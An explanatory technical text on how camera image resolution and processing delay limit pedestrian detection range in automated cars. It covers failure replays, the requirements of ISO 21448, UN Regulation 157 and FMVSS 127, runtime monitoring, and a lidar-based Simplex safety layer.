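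A simulator may draw distant pedestrians more clearly than a real camera would record them through rain and a windscreen. The engineer can check this by plotting recall against pixel height for simulated and real images. If recall is higher on the simulated images, the simulator will make a small input image look safer than it is. Test tracks use the real camera but usually allow far fewer runs and a limited choice of dummies, weather and backgrounds.

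### Finding the cause of a failure

After a failure, replaying the same scene with different settings can separate lost detail from delay. Suppose a car at 30 m/s hits a pedestrian. It needs 75 m to brake, and the replays give these invented results:

| Replay | Distance left when the brakes take hold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, computing delay removed | 118 m | Stops |
| Deployed size, computing delay removed | 83 m | Stops |
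| Deployed size, real delay | 71 m | Hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h |
| Full size, with its longer real delay | 100 m | Stops |

Shrinking the image left the car 35 m less in which to stop, and the delay took away another 12 m. Removing either loss would have prevented the collision, and the last replay shows that a larger input would have helped despite its longer delay. If the car had still hit the pedestrian with full-size images and no delay, the engineer would look for another cause, such as poor contrast, missing training examples or a planning error.

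The full-size replay needs a detector trained on full-size images, because one trained at another size may fail for an unrelated reason. It also needs the original camera images, so the car has to save them around collisions and hard braking. Replaying the scene with the image shifted by a pixel or two shows whether the result was luck. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only six of 20 shifted versions, the pedestrian is near the limit of what it can detect.

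The comparison is valid only until the replayed system would have acted differently from the real car. After that, the recorded images no longer show what the camera would have seen, and the engineer needs a simulation.

### What standards and rules require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian because the image is too small. The standard requires manufacturers to identify conditions that could trigger such failures, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and justify the remaining risk. It doesn't set an image resolution or detection range. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software.

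*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum detection range. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and oncoming traffic is physically separated. The original version, which entered into force in January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

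The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for wear over the car's lifetime. The manufacturer declares this range, and an independent testing body checks on a track that the car detects a road user at least that far away. The table adds the braking distance, the time left for delay and the height of a 1.7 m pedestrian in the image from the 60° example camera.

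| Maximum speed | Minimum range | Braking at 5 m/s² | Time left for delay | Pedestrian, full / half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s | 61 / 31 px |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s | 47 / 24 px |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s | 31 / 16 px |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s | 19 / 9 px |

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), interpolating between the regulation's values gives a required range of 106 m. This is more than the 90 m in the acceptance example because the regulation assumes gentler braking. At 130 km/h, the example camera puts fewer than 20 pixels on a pedestrian at the required range, even before the image is downscaled. The sensing requirements don't specify a resolution or a type of sensor, so a manufacturer could use a narrower lens, radar or lidar.

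GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement to UN Regulation No. 157 that was adopted in June 2025 and mainly concerns lane changes and wording. It also lists a sixth supplement to the current series as under consideration.

The US automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, tests only how the vehicle behaves. The August 2026 text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets no resolution or detection range. Without help from the driver, a car must avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h. It must also avoid adult pedestrian dummies, including in the dark, with a top test speed of 55 to 65 km/h depending on how the dummy moves. The tests are run on dry roads in clear weather.

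The pedestrian tests are a poor check of whether resolution is high enough for motorway speeds. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 6 m/s², the most demanding adult test requires a detection range of about 32 m. At that distance, a 1.7 m pedestrian would be 20 pixels tall in the example camera's image at a scale factor of 0.22.

Another test depends more on delay. A child dummy walks out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. At the closest permitted spacing, the dummy comes into view about 1.6 s before impact, when the car is 22 m away. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 16 m, which leaves about 0.4 s to detect the dummy and apply the brakes.

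The rule currently applies to most new vehicles from September 2029, but NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has proposed delaying it until September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 24 November 2026). In NHTSA's preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. An industry group has also challenged the rule in court, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in April 2026 that the case was on hold (*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

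### Monitoring the system while it drives

A car can meet every requirement in testing and still lose detection range on the road because of fog, a dirty lens or an overheated computer. A monitor can spot late outputs by checking when the image behind each result was captured. It should run on a separate processor so that an overloaded GPU can't delay the warning. It should also check the image size in use, because a scheduler that shrinks images to meet its deadline can hide the overload.

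The monitor can convert the current detection range R into a speed limit. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = −aL + √(a²L² + 2aR).

If the car brakes at a = 6 m/s² after a delay of L = 0.5 s, reducing its detection range from 90 to 60 m lowers the highest speed at which it can stop within that range from 30 to 24 m/s (86 km/h). On a wet road, where the car brakes at 3 m/s², the highest speed for a 60 m range is about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

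The United Nations regulation similarly requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. The system must also check its own performance continuously. The regulation suggests, as an example, confirming after each start that the system has detected an object at or beyond its declared range.

Detecting a large object far away doesn't prove that the system could detect a small one at the same distance. A lorry 3.5 m tall at 150 m has the same height in pixels as a 1.7 m pedestrian at 73 m. If a monitor sees the system detect that lorry, it should use 73 m, not 150 m, when estimating how far away the system can detect pedestrians.

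The US rule requires a warning light if the braking system adjusts its performance so that it no longer meets the requirements. According to the text in eCFR, this applies even when no part has failed. A car that switched to smaller images when hot would therefore have to warn the driver if it could not pass the tests with those images.

When the system can no longer drive safely, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the failing part. Regulation 157 requires the system to ask the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, to perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, since stopping in a fast lane can cause a collision.

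### A lidar check with a proven range

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a simpler safety layer that monitors a driving network and can override it. The safety layer uses lidar and a geometric method instead of a neural network. The researchers' earlier work proved that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the software settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The method then guarantees detection of a 1.7 m pedestrian out to 150 m, but of a 0.5 m obstacle only out to 30 m. With the braking and delay used above, a car that has to stop for the smaller obstacle can drive at no more than 58 km/h.

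An earlier version, Perception Simplex, made the car stop for any nearby obstacle the network had missed, including ones in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex uses the network's lane detection to reduce unnecessary stops. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther away. The safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the planner and accept the planner's new path if it passes the safety check.

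Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in CARLA, with a stationary obstacle, clear daylight and no traffic. They replayed the network's actions from an empty road so that it behaved as if it had failed to detect the obstacle. Each system drove each scene ten times.

| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
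| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safety layers stopped the car, which ended the run. In a separate test in nuPlan, another driving simulator, the planner received the obstacle's position and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers did not test both forms of communication in one system.

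Even if the ten successful runs were independent, a collision rate of up to 26% would still be plausible. The argument for safety therefore depends on the geometric proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a child running into the road. The lidar in the CARLA test took only two measurements a second, so a car moving at 30 m/s would travel 15 m between them.

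The system also depends on correct lane detection. If the network misses an obstacle and places the lane wrongly, the safety layer may treat an obstacle ahead as being in the next lane. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the probability of an unsafe action is

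f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

For f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, this is 56%, compared with 20% for Perception Simplex and 92% for the network alone. Bansal and colleagues treat this case as outside the guarantee of either safety layer. The case could matter for downscaled camera images, because low resolution may degrade lane and obstacle detection together.

Under their analysis, the safety layer must not use any output that feeds the obstacle detector it is checking, so it needs a separate path for sensor data. A second camera network that receives the same shrunken image would break this rule, because resizing could remove the same pedestrian from both networks' input.

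The safety layer must also avoid braking too often. One test in the US rule limits how much a car may brake as it drives at 80 km/h between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart. A safety layer that stops for obstacles beside the lane, as Perception Simplex did in nine of ten runs, could fail that test.
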